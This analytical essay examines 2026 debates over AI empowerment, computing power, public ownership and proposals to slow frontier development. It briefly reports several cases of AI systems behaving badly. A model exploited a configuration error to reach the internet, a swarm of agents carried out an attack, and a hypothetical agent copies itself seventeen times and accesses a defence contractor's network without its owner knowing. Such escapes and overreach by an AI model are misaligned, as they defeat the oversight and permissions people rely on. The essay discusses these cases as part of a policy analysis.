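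Zuckerberg answers in Meta's essay that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because there is little money in it. He would control physical materials, speed up the approval of new treatments, and change course if harmful examples begin to appear. The historical record is somewhat reassuring, but it comes from a period when the work took rare expertise, and AI may remove that obstacle. Changing course after the first examples is reasonable for a danger that starts small, but a pandemic might not start small. Controls on materials take time to set up, so, as with the DNA screening software, there is some reason to hold back the riskiest capabilities until those controls are in place.

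### Computing power and self-improving AI

Zuckerberg's case for building more data centres rests on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs better versions of itself. He imagines a system that learns to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of power. Suppose the world has 100 units of computing power and one lab gives two of them to such a system. Those two units would do the work of 200, so the lab would have about twice as much effective computing power as the rest of the world, which has the other 98.

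His remedy is for Meta and like-minded companies to build enough capacity to keep pace in self-improvement while people direct the "significant majority" of that capacity. But by his own figures, a majority of the hardware may not be enough. If Meta gives 80 of its 100 units to people and 20 to a self-improving system that becomes 100 times as efficient, the system has the equivalent of 2,000 units and people direct less than 4% of the effective total. If Meta installed the improvements on all its machines, people would again direct 80%. The promise therefore depends on how quickly Meta passes improvements on, and on whether the self-improving system gives Meta access to them.

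Meta must take part because other labs will, so this part of the argument comes from competition between labs, and the goal of empowering individuals adds nothing to it. A lab that wants to cure diseases or automate every office could reason the same way, since it also needs to keep up in self-improvement if it wants its values to count. If all the labs accepted a limit on self-improvement, Meta could serve just as many people with fewer data centres.

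### Where foreign rivals come in

Zuckerberg has one argument for quick releases that does rest on empowerment. In Meta's essay, the most dangerous scenario for the balance of power is that leading labs train powerful models and keep them for themselves. In September he told Alex Heath that labs which do this are "quite dangerous", as The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’* reports. A lab with a secret model six months ahead of anything the public can use has an advantage over everyone else, and nobody outside the lab can examine the model.

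But a lab can close that gap in two ways. It can release its model sooner, or it can stop training stronger ones until the public catches up. Either way, the lab and the public end up with the same models, so if the worry is unequal power, slower training addresses it as well as faster release does.

Zuckerberg's argument against slower training depends on competition from foreign rivals. He writes that labs copy innovations within months, that even a two-month advantage is extremely valuable, and that falling behind in AI would almost certainly be a bigger national security problem than any specific issue that arises in developing it. The rule against delaying releases "even by a month" depends on these claims. They may be right, but they have little to do with empowering individuals. If the goal is to keep America ahead of China, a lab that automates every office helps as much as one that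 gives everyone a personal agent.

Even as an argument about rivals, it proves less than Zuckerberg wants. If a government reviews a model for a month before release, the country's technical lead doesn't necessarily shrink by a month, because the company can train its next model during the review. The company does lose sales and perhaps users, which could eventually leave it with less to spend on research.

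His two aims also conflict. To spread power, he wants American labs to publish strong open models, and he wants the law to protect distillation because "you can learn from anything you can observe". Chinese labs can also download open models and observe outputs. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distillation, as Chan and Ortutay note. Zuckerberg thinks America gains influence when the world uses American models, and that influence may be worth more than secrecy. But openness gives away part of America's lead, which matters if two months are as precious as he says.

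Fast copying also weakens the case that Meta has to lead. If companies absorb each other's innovations within months and the law protects distillation, a company that cared mainly about ordinary people could stay a few months behind the frontier and give everyone a cheap version of what the leaders had. Meta plans something similar with its own models. According to Infobae, it wants to train larger ones and then distil them into smaller, more efficient ones for personal agents. A stronger frontier does produce better tools this way, but the larger model could be another company's, unless rivals stop releasing theirs or self-improving AI makes the leaders impossible to catch.

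### Meta's statements since the essay

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies and countries coordinate a slowdown. Zuckerberg rejected the idea. In a post on X quoted in ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he wrote that every lab has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely at whatever pace that requires. He added that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safe and secure, without first asking others to do the same. The Express Tribune reports that later that month he told NBC News, "I don't think that we need some kind of industrywide coordination."

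So Zuckerberg accepts some delays. Meta chose to wait for months, yet he warns that a policy imposing a one-month delay could endanger American leadership. The difference seems to be who decides and what is delayed, since Meta held back an agent, which is a product built on a model, and not a model itself. Meta's experience is still mildly encouraging for supporters of caution, because delaying one product for several months evidently did not put the company out of the race. By October it was reporting its first frontier models, Muse Wonder, which Infobae says perform on par with those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

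Zuckerberg's case against coordination is that companies already have incentives to make their models safe, because users will avoid agents that don't do what they ask and companies face large liabilities if their models cause harm. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) also quotes him as saying that trust and alignment are becoming the capabilities that distinguish models. This is plausible for faults that users notice, since a lab whose agent books the wrong flights will lose customers. Liability also gives companies a reason to prevent harm to people who don't use their models, but only up to the amount they can pay, and a pandemic would cause more damage than any company could cover.

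If a two-month advantage is as valuable as Zuckerberg wrote in August, labs also have a strong incentive not to stop and fix the problems they find. In the September post he urged other labs to join Meta in spending most of their computing power on serving people instead of "racing towards recursive self-improvement". In the August essay he had argued that any lab that doesn't give self-improvement a substantial share will fall behind. A lab could do both, perhaps by giving 70% to customers and 30% to self-improvement. But if a rival raises its self-improvement share to 50%, the first lab has a reason to follow, and Zuckerberg has turned down the agreement that would stop them.

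In November, after a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude's help, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that models will clearly be intelligent enough to automate all AI research. He added that he finds it hard to imagine people keeping control over unconstrained self-improvement. In *Superintelligence is arriving*, Raj (2026) quotes him calling it "lazy thinking" to treat superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only problem left. Four months earlier, Zuckerberg had written that whether superintelligence will exist is not the defining question.

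Wang also appeals to empowerment. According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he wants technology that gives all humans "greater agency and empowerment" and thinks this will probably require the whole industry to depart from its "default path". The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* notes that he doesn't say whether Meta is on that path. When readers objected, he cited the Muse delay and Zuckerberg's call to spend most computing power on customers. Meanwhile, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Superintelligence is arriving* that Meta has raised the lower end of its planned 2026 capital spending from $115 billion in January to $135 billion in October, mostly because of AI infrastructure.

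## The argument that tools sideline regulation and redistribution

Some critics object to the empowerment race whether or not they believe Meta's forecasts. They think people are losing influence because a few companies own the most powerful systems and decide what to do with them. Better products from those companies wouldn't change who owns them, and a company could keep every promise it makes about personal AI while still giving its users no say in what it builds next.

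### Techno-solutionism

This objection predates today's AI. Evgeny Morozov, who writes about technology and politics, borrowed the word "solutionism" from architecture for his 2013 book *To Save Everything, Click Here*. In an excerpt published in Policy Options, he uses it to describe the habit of recasting complicated social situations as neat problems that a computer can solve. People often disagree about what the problem is, but he argues that solutionists start from an answer and so settle the disagreement without examining it.

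Morozov uses online courses as an example. They work well if a university's purpose is to get facts to as many students as possible for each dollar, but they may not if its purpose is to teach critical thinking. Research at Williams College, an American liberal arts college, found that students' personal contact with professors predicted their intellectual success better than their grades or choice of subject did. Morozov accepts that both kinds of teaching could coexist, but he expects administrators short of money to choose the cheaper kind and support for more demanding reforms to fade.

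That is an early form of the crowding-out charge, and it depends on both reforms needing the same budget. This reasoning doesn't transfer easily to AI regulation. A liability law costs a government little, so it can pass one and still subscribe to an AI tutor. For AI tools to crowd out regulation, something other than money would have to run short, such as legislators' time or voters' interest.

Ten years later, in *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, Morozov (2023) made the same criticism of companies that hope to build AI smarter than people. He quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who said that humanity probably needs such AI to survive because our problems seem too big to solve without better tools. Morozov answers that tools often just help people put up with a problem. In 2017, a technology venture in Chicago offered subway passengers rewards for travelling outside peak hours, which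 helped them adapt to a deteriorating system without anyone having to find the money to improve it.

Adapting is sometimes the right choice, since new track takes years to build and passengers want more room soon. But the example also applies to work. An AI tutor can retrain a bookkeeper whose employer has automated her job. Retraining may be the best thing for her, but it doesn't settle whether the employer should share what it saved. The charge of solutionism fits Zuckerberg's essays better than it fits Drago and Laine, who call for a good deal of legislation as well as tools.

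### Access without ownership

Scott (2026), writing for Truthout, applies the idea to two open letters from July 2026. One, signed by more than 270 companies and organisations including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, supports open-weight models, which users can download. In the other, Pacing the Frontier, employees of AI companies asked the US government to help slow development. Scott argues that both letters, despite their apparent opposition, would leave private ownership intact. AI would spread through schools, offices and government departments while a handful of companies kept the strongest systems and the data centres that run them.

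Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* aims to give Americans "greater control over the technology they rely on". Scott's article helps show how much control that is. Weights are the numerical settings that training produces. A town library that downloads them can run the model, adapt it and keep its readers' records off a commercial server. It usually can't see the training data or the full training code. It earns nothing from the model's success elsewhere and has no vote on the next model. To run a large model, it also needs chips or cloud computing, which it will probably buy from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft or Google, all of which signed the letter. A police force with a large database can do much more with the same download than the library can.

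Scott is right that access differs from ownership, but a copy of a model is worth more than he allows if nobody can take it back, since its maker can't raise the price or withdraw it. He concedes that this gives researchers in the Global South some independence, but he also counts it as a danger, because nobody can fully retrieve or repair a harmful model once people have copied it. These points conflict, because a model that the company can no longer control is also beyond the control of the public authorities Scott wants in charge.

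Daly makes the point about ownership more vividly: "Giving everyone a terminal connected to the king's computer does not distribute the kingdom." He also argues that Meta's plan to auction computing power faces a dilemma. If intelligence stays scarce enough to auction, the wealthy will get more of it, and if it becomes abundant, there will be nothing to auction.

Daly's best argument responds to Zuckerberg's prediction that trials will be fairer if both sides have a superintelligent lawyer. Daly expects each side's machine to produce endless motions and document requests, which would make the case more expensive for both without changing who wins. A court could prevent this by capping the number of filings. But then the tool's usefulness to a tenant would depend on a rule, which supports Daly's broader claim that politics decides who gains from an invention. He points out, for example, that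 workers had to fight for the eight-hour day.

To show that Zuckerberg's choice is a false one, Daly proposes more than audits and liability. He would make data centres pay their full costs, enforce existing privacy law, fund public research, and demand evidence before schools and hospitals adopt AI. None of this requires a central superintelligence. However, these proposals only partly address who should run a superintelligence if one is built. Daly doubts that one is near, but if he is wrong, privacy law and hospital trials would not settle that question.

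### Who does the empowering

In *Information Access of the Oppressed*, Mitra, Neophytou and Gururaja (2026) object to a division that most accounts of the race assume, in which one group makes the tools and everyone else receives them. They draw on Paulo Freire, the Brazilian educator who criticised schools for treating knowledge as a gift from the teacher. Freire thought oppressed people have to take part in freeing themselves, because a liberator who acts for them keeps them dependent.

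In the same way, engineers who build search engines and chatbots decide what would help people, and users can only accept or reject it. Mitra and colleagues distinguish engineers from users by power, so a nurse who can program but isn't allowed to change her hospital's chatbot is still a user. Inviting her to a consultation doesn't help much if the engineers choose the participants and can overrule them. Decentralising the infrastructure doesn't help much either if the people who dominate elsewhere also dominate the new platform. Mitra and colleagues propose leaving a platform unfinished so that communities can alter, maintain and govern it.

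This would take a lot of unpaid work from people who may have little spare time, and most people don't want to maintain a search engine. A community can also mistreat its own minorities. Still, their argument suggests a useful test for any tool described as empowering, which is whether its users can change it or only decide whether to use it.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the technology industry, makes the general criticism most directly in two reports. *A Roadmap for Action* calls the dispute over AI "a fight about power, not progress". *Artificial Power* adds that the path the industry presents as inevitable would disenfranchise much of the public whether or not the technology works well. On this view, better tools are the wrong measure of empowerment, since a country could have many capable tools while a few firms set the terms on which everyone used them.

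### Liability and public ownership

Critics can also help AI companies by accident. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, observe that "AI" covers many unrelated technologies. They argue that protesting against it as one unstoppable force repeats the companies' own advertising and lets the people who made the decisions escape blame. They want accountability to be better enforced and existing regulation to be used in new ways.

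Liability is the clearest example. Before a court can make a company pay for harm, someone has to establish whose product caused it. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder whose AI agent offers to speed up a slow internet connection. The householder accepts, and the agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' systems. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Each company's system denies responsibility, and some of the agents no longer exist.

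Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company that AI systems run and identifiable people own. Every official act would carry a digital certificate, so a court could always find an owner. The proposal would make people answerable for what their agents do. But it would also let AI systems manage property, which Drago and Laine want to prevent, and that could speed up displacement.

Other critics want the public to own AI or a share of its profits. In *On the Need for an AI Public Option*, Schneier calls for governments to train models themselves. He argues that paying start-ups to challenge the large companies is self-defeating, because those companies rent them computing power and often end up buying them. A public model would be an empowering tool that no shareholder could withdraw. However, a government could misuse it, and a model built on a modest budget would probably stay behind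 the frontier.

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate that would leave AI companies in business but give the public half of each. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would cover companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from large AI models, data centres, AI hardware or advanced robotics. Each would pay a tax in newly issued shares until the Treasury held 50% of it. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, halving every existing owner's stake. The new shares would match each existing class, so a founder's share of the votes would fall from 60% to 30%, for example, and the public would hold 50%.

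A seven-member commission would cast the public's votes and appoint directors, who could put worker welfare and public safety ahead of profit. The President would choose the commissioners from congressional leaders' lists, with at most four from any one party. According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, an annual payout of 5% could start at more than $1,000 a person. Paying out 5% of $7 trillion would be $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of the roughly 340 million people in the United States.

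Finding the cash would be harder. Under the bill, no payout may require the fund to sell its shares, so most of the money would have to come from dividends, and companies that are spending heavily on data centres have little to distribute. Daly reports that Meta's free cash flow had dropped to $784 million. Congress would also have to approve the money and decide how to spend it, so nobody would be entitled to a payout.

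Sanders says Americans must be able to slow AI down, and his bill would let the commission block a single company's plans. But it also forbids the commission to use its votes in ways that coordinate how rival companies compete, which might rule out a slowdown across the industry. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* warns that public directors with the same goals on every board would coordinate the companies anyway, and that nobody could enforce the ban. In PJ Media, Adam Thierer, an advocate of lightly regulated innovation, objects that a government that owned half of the industry would probably not develop very good AI, though this matters less to people who want the frontier to slow down.

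Public ownership could also make voters less willing to restrain AI companies. A household that depends on an AI dividend has a reason to want AI profits to grow, even if the growth comes from replacing workers. The commission's duty to protect workers would partly counteract this, but the more of the country's income came from the fund, the more voters would lose from restraints on the companies.

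AI companies don't reject redistribution outright. According to the bill's findings, OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund and Anthropic a sovereign wealth fund. AP reports that Donald Trump and Altman have both shown interest in giving the public a stake, though Sanders goes much further. So a company can promise tools and endorse some redistribution, but endorsing a fund costs it far less than giving up half of its shares.

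### Whether people could defend a transfer

Defenders of tools reply that tools that keep people needed have to come first, because everything else people win depends on their being able to defend it. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every household $40,000 a year, then cuts the payment to $20,000 twenty years later. The households can't strike, as workers could if they lost half their wages, because nobody needs their work. They can't withhold taxes either, because the companies pay the taxes, and if machines do the policing, the government doesn't have to worry that officers will side with a crowd. The households can still vote, but their votes count only as long as the people in power respect the result.

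*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes where this could end, with people keeping their votes and formal authority after the real decisions have moved elsewhere. In Sahoo's simulation, standard safeguards delay the point of no return from 15–20 years to 25–35 but do not prevent it. These figures are weak evidence because they mostly follow from an assumption Sahoo built into the equations, that bypassing people makes them less able to object later. Sahoo's remedies are also political. They include budgets for long-term institutions that only a supermajority could change. A legislature could protect a redistributive transfer in the same way.

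Pensioners are a counterexample to the reply. Most have stopped working, yet in many democracies they defend their pensions very well. The comparison isn't perfect, because most workers hope to draw a pension themselves one day, and people living on transfers in a fully automated economy would have no such allies. But it suggests that being paid depends less on being needed than the reply assumes.

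Alaska's dividend is a less reassuring example. The state has paid it to residents for decades from an oil-funded investment fund, and the findings in Sanders's bill put it at $3,284 a person in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. Oil and investment income fluctuate, so the drop doesn't prove that politicians took the money. But it does show that a payment can shrink this much in three years even when its recipients keep the right to vote.

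The reply also relies on tools giving people more leverage than transfers do, but whether they do depends on the tool. A translator has leverage if she can withhold something her clients need and can't easily get from anyone else. An AI system that lets her work five times as fast gives her no leverage if it also lets any beginner match her, because her clients lose nothing when she leaves. A system that makes her knowledge of Turkish contract law more valuable would also raise her productivity, while making her harder to replace.

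If the translator rents the system, its provider also has leverage over her. Morozov describes how some towns relied on Uber's subsidised rides in place of buses and trains, until investors demanded returns and Uber raised its prices. The translator's provider could raise its prices too, much as a government could cut her transfer, but she has no vote on what the provider charges. A model that runs on her own computer would protect her from this, so defenders of tools have good reason to care about who controls the tools.

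Ownership needs protection too, because a share is a legal claim, and a government that could safely ignore its citizens could cancel shares as well as payments. Under Sanders's bill, people wouldn't hold shares in their own names, and a later Congress could abolish the commission by ordinary legislation. The bill would also put half of every large AI company under one body, close to the concentration of power that Drago and Laine fear. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, so shares in citizens' own names would probably be harder to take back, though the AI companies would surely cite the same clause against Sanders's tax.

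Even if the reply is right about leverage, it doesn't follow that tools should come before legislation. Drago and Laine expect tools only to prolong the period in which people are needed. If leverage is going to run out, early legislation becomes more urgent, because people should use their leverage while they have it to win rights that will be hard to repeal.

Some critics now accept part of the defenders' view. In AI Now's *Facing a Changing Industry, AI Activists Rethink Their Strategy*, Amba Kak, the institute's co-executive director, says that government policy won't succeed unless people build power from below. She and the defenders both think that a law needs people with leverage behind it, but she looks to political organisation for that leverage, which doesn't require anyone to be more productive than a machine.

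### Policy as a way to get better tools

In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, the economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) treat tools and regulation as compatible. They want AI that works alongside people, and argue that the market will supply too little of it without government help.

Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable. This is a stricter standard than raising output, and only one of the translator's two systems meets it. Their reasons for the shortage of such technology include the incentives of firms and developers, the industry's tendency to stay on its existing path, and an ideology that favours automation. Employers' incentives can favour replacing workers over training them. If a hospital pays for a system that turns new nurses into skilled diagnosticians, the nurses can take the skill to another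 hospital, but if it buys software that replaces some of them, it keeps the savings.

Taxes can tilt the choice further toward automation. Suppose a worker costs a firm $50,000 and software that does the same job costs $54,000. If the firm also owes $7,500 in payroll tax on the wage and nothing on the software, the worker costs $57,500 and the firm automates, even though the software uses more resources. According to the Hamilton Project, which published the proposals, they are meant to bring taxes on hiring and training closer to those on equipment and software. If the firm owed the same rate on both, it would keep the worker.

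They also suggest government grants and prize competitions for pro-worker systems, investment in health care and education, and a formal say for workers in how employers use AI. Stronger antitrust enforcement would make room for companies with a different business model. New legal protections would discourage "expertise theft". The term might cover an insurer that records how its best claims assessors make decisions and trains their replacement on the recordings.

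AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) replies that governments can't steer technology this precisely. Citing the economist Joshua Gans, it argues that technology's effects on jobs are unpredictable and depend on millions of business decisions. This is a good objection to grants, because an official who funds an AI assistant for nurses has to guess whether hospitals will use it to train nurses or to employ fewer of them. The objection is weaker against the tax proposal, because a government that taxes labour and software equally doesn't have to predict which products will help workers. It also stops giving firms a tax incentive to choose products that don't.

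The tax change would also work with existing models. If a firm no longer saved $7,500 by replacing a worker, it would have more reason to buy software that makes the worker better at the job.

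## The argument for slowing the frontier, and whether competition allows it

Someone who wants software that makes workers and citizens more capable can also want the most powerful models to arrive later. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Vitalik Buterin of Ethereum, for example, each have technologies they would like people to build and have proposed ways to hold back frontier AI in the meantime.

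### Aguirre's limited tools

Aguirre's programme comes from his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, last revised March 2025). He too describes a race, but he thinks every company and country in it will lose. If the race continues much longer, he writes, the winner will be "AI itself", a faster and cheaper alternative to people that would take over their work, then their decisions and eventually their civilisation.

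Aguirre wants governments to close the "gates" to AI that is smarter than people, autonomous and general-purpose all at once. A program that spots tumours better than any radiologist but can do nothing else would still be allowed. A system that outperforms people at most things and carries out plans on its own could replace them across the whole economy, and he would not let anyone build it yet. People would still get AI for medicine, research and consumer products, which he expects to be enormously beneficial if designers manage the remaining risks well.

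Aguirre proposes hard limits on computing power, stronger liability and comprehensive safety standards, and thinks all three are technically possible today. The limits on computing power are the most direct. Training a frontier model takes large data centres full of specialised chips, and an inspector can count chips much more easily than judge what a finished model can do. But researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same hardware, so a government would have to lower the limit over time.

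Aguirre cites as precedents the limits that governments have set on nuclear technology, space weapons and the bioengineering of humans. Bioengineering is a weaker precedent for AI because nobody was earning billions from genetically engineered babies when governments restricted the practice. Nuclear technology is closer to AI because it has large civilian and military uses. Governments have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but not stopped it.

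Aguirre's best argument is that governments can reverse a decision to hold back, but may not be able to recover from letting someone build a system that nobody can control. If they hold back now, humanity can still decide to go further later, after a global discussion and with strong safety guarantees. However, some people would die waiting for cures. Dario Amodei of Anthropic writes that his father died of a disease a few years before a cure arrived. A slowdown is easier to defend if medical tools keep improving during it, as Aguirre intends.

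Limited tools may not stay limited, though. Suppose a travel assistant suggests flights and its user books them. The next version books the flight itself, and the one after that rebooks a cancelled connection overnight and moves money between accounts to pay for it. Each step saves the user time and helps the company keep up with its competitors. Every version could use the same model, because much of an agent's independence comes from its scaffolding and the permissions its owner grants. In that case, a limit on training would not prevent the change.

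Liability would solve part of the problem. If a company had to pay for any harm its assistant did unsupervised, it would probably make the assistant ask for the user's approval before moving money. But it would still give the assistant more freedom wherever the savings exceeded the damages it expected to pay. The problem has also grown since Aguirre wrote, because millions of people now use agents such as Meta's Muse. Governments would have to limit the autonomy of products that people already like, which is harder than banning something nobody has tried.

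### Buterin's brake on computing power

d/acc began with Buterin's essay *My techno-optimism*, published in November 2023. Cleaner indoor air is a good example of what he wanted to speed up, because it protects pupils from an airborne virus whoever runs the country and gives nobody a new weapon. The idea soon attracted company founders. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice, reports that the incubator Entrepreneur First launched a start-up programme for defensive technology.

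The essay is optimistic partly because later technology helped repair the smog, acid rain and ozone loss that earlier technology caused. But people had years to notice those problems and respond, and they might not have that time with an AI that escapes control. AI may also help attackers more than defenders in some fields. For example, a developer can train a system to manipulate people by measuring how often it changes their minds. Training one to protect people from manipulation is harder, because the developer first needs a way to tell good reasons from bad ones.

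By January 2025, Buterin also wanted a way to slow AI development. His follow-up, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), proposes starting with liability rules and turning to a "soft pause" if those prove too weak. Windows Central quotes him as wanting the world to be able to cut available computing power by roughly 90–99% for one to two years "at a critical period". He argues that a year in "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacency.

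Buterin asked for the ability to make this cut later, but he did not name a test result or an event that should trigger it. That is the largest gap in the proposal, because people who disagree about the dangers of AI will also disagree about whether the critical period has come.

The most developed version of the pause would put a trusted chip in industrial AI hardware. The hardware would keep running only if three international bodies signed their approval every week. Each signature would cover every machine at once, so the three bodies could not shut down one country's data centres and leave another's running.

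Such a pause would also interrupt many empowering tools, because switching off industrial hardware would stop a hospital's diagnostic assistant as well as the training of the next frontier model. A limit on training alone would leave existing models in use. Tools that run on people's own computers would keep working during the pause, which gives Buterin another reason to favour decentralised technology.

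Both men want better tools, and neither concludes that the frontier must move faster. The earlier example, in which people got a tool in year three and their replacements arrived in year four, shows why these views are consistent. If governments halted frontier training for two years as soon as models were good enough for the tool, the tool would still arrive in year three, but the replacements wouldn't arrive until year six, so the tool's lead would grow from one year to three. If the halt began before those models existed, it would delay both by two years and the lead would stay at one year.

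In *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that AI should maximise human empowerment. They give this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. So even a frontier company does not treat the goal of empowerment as settling how fast to develop AI.

### Why neither developer slows down alone

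The defenders of tools can accept all of this and still say that nobody is in a position to stop. An example shows why they are partly right. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

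If two competing developers both slow down, they have time to make their models safe and neither falls behind. If both race, they take more risks without getting ahead of each other. If only one races, it wins the market, and the other loses customers while still facing the dangers of its rival's models.

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed down.

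A shared rule changes the result. Suppose a government imposes a fine worth two points on any developer that races. Racing against a slow rival now brings 2, less than the 3 from slowing down. Racing against a fast rival brings −1, less than the 0 from slowing down. Both developers slow down without having to trust each other, because each does better by slowing down whatever the other does.

The fine works only if someone can detect racing. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the expected fine drops to one point, which cancels the advantage of racing. The government would need better inspectors or a larger fine to deter racing.

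Verification can also help where no authority can impose fines, such as between rival states. Suppose the numbers in the table are monthly payoffs under a year-long agreement, and each side resumes racing once it learns that the other has cheated. Keeping the agreement brings each side 36 points over the year. A side that cheats from the first day and is discovered after two months gets 8 points before discovery and 10 afterwards, for a total of 18. Cheating would bring it more than 36 points only if it stayed hidden for more than eight months.

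This result holds only if the gain from cheating is modest. If AI can improve itself quickly, two months of undetected cheating might produce a lead that nobody can close, and the cheat would stand to gain far more than four points a month. An agreement on self-improving AI would therefore need inspectors who notice violations within days or weeks.

*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, describes four ways to organise a pause, all based on tests for dangerous capabilities. In the loosest version, developers pause voluntarily and public pressure is the only sanction. In the next, they agree in advance on the conditions for pausing. In the third, one auditor tests everyone's models, and all the participants pause if any model fails. In the strictest, the law requires both the tests and the pause. The voluntary version barely changes developers' incentives,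 while the legal one can add fines or stronger penalties.

Proposals to slow down by agreement face a legal obstacle, because a deal between competitors to hold back their products can look like a cartel. An article in Lawfare argues that uncertainty about antitrust law already discourages AI companies from cooperating on safety, and that the problem is worst for a coordinated pause. It quotes one market-leading company as saying "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A legislature could help a lot by making clear that such an agreement is lawful.

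### What happened in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is evidence for the defenders, because it matches the table's prediction for a developer that expects its rivals to keep going.

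The staff letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) followed in July and called for an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. Its signatories wanted the option to slow down, but did not say that anyone should use it yet. One signatory was John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, where Drago and Laine now work. The company promotes tools over full automation, and evidently people there can also want a way to slow the frontier.

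In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called for a slowdown. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. After the Hugging Face attack, he also feared that a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6–12 months. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about safety, but he now believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

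Under his three-step plan, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democracies would agree on common standards and limits, and governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday. Their endorsements are weak evidence that they intend to slow down, though, because a company that intends to race also benefits if its rivals slow down.

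Later that month, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments and repaired the flaws they found. Altman and Brockman later wrote that the pause had a "real competitive cost". The pause shows that a leading company can stop briefly and stay in business. But OpenAI was repairing its own security, which it had good reason to do whatever its rivals did.

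On 29 September, the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. The Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) that the president had ruled out holding the industry back. His refusal matters because the US government could impose a shared rule on all the leading American labs. However, another president or Congress could decide differently. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon and reports growing calls for restrictions.

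Anthropic's delay was the longest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei disclosed that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

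Google kept releasing models in the meantime. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's plan, counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. In the table, a developer that slows down against a fast rival gets nothing, but Anthropic slowed down anyway. Perhaps a short delay hurts a developer less than the table implies, or perhaps Anthropic gained enough from the safety work to make up for the delay. Under either explanation, we still don't know whether a company could wait two years.

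Amodei also announced a smaller experiment, in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes future models more capable. Olle Häggström, a long-standing critic of the race, thinks the wait is absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he ought to stop. He optimistically supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability, in which case the waits would add up to 84 days.

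Amodei wants Congress to require much more, an initial wait of 60–90 days that a qualified agency could extend. Over Häggström's six generations, that adds up to 360–540 days, about the extra year or more that Amodei said would be so valuable. The real delay would be shorter, because developers could keep working with older models and human researchers during each wait. Still, the difference between 14 days and 90 fits the table well, since a company acting alone offers two weeks but would accept three months if the law held its rivals to the same wait.

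By early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios column. In 2026, individual companies stopped or delayed some of their training for days or weeks, but nobody achieved a lasting slowdown that bound several companies.

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this answer mixes up two questions, and he would like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties. If Amodei said yes, he would disagree with Aguirre only about what is achievable. If he said no, competition would not be his real reason for continuing, and he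 would have to rely on AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely.

### Who would hold the brake

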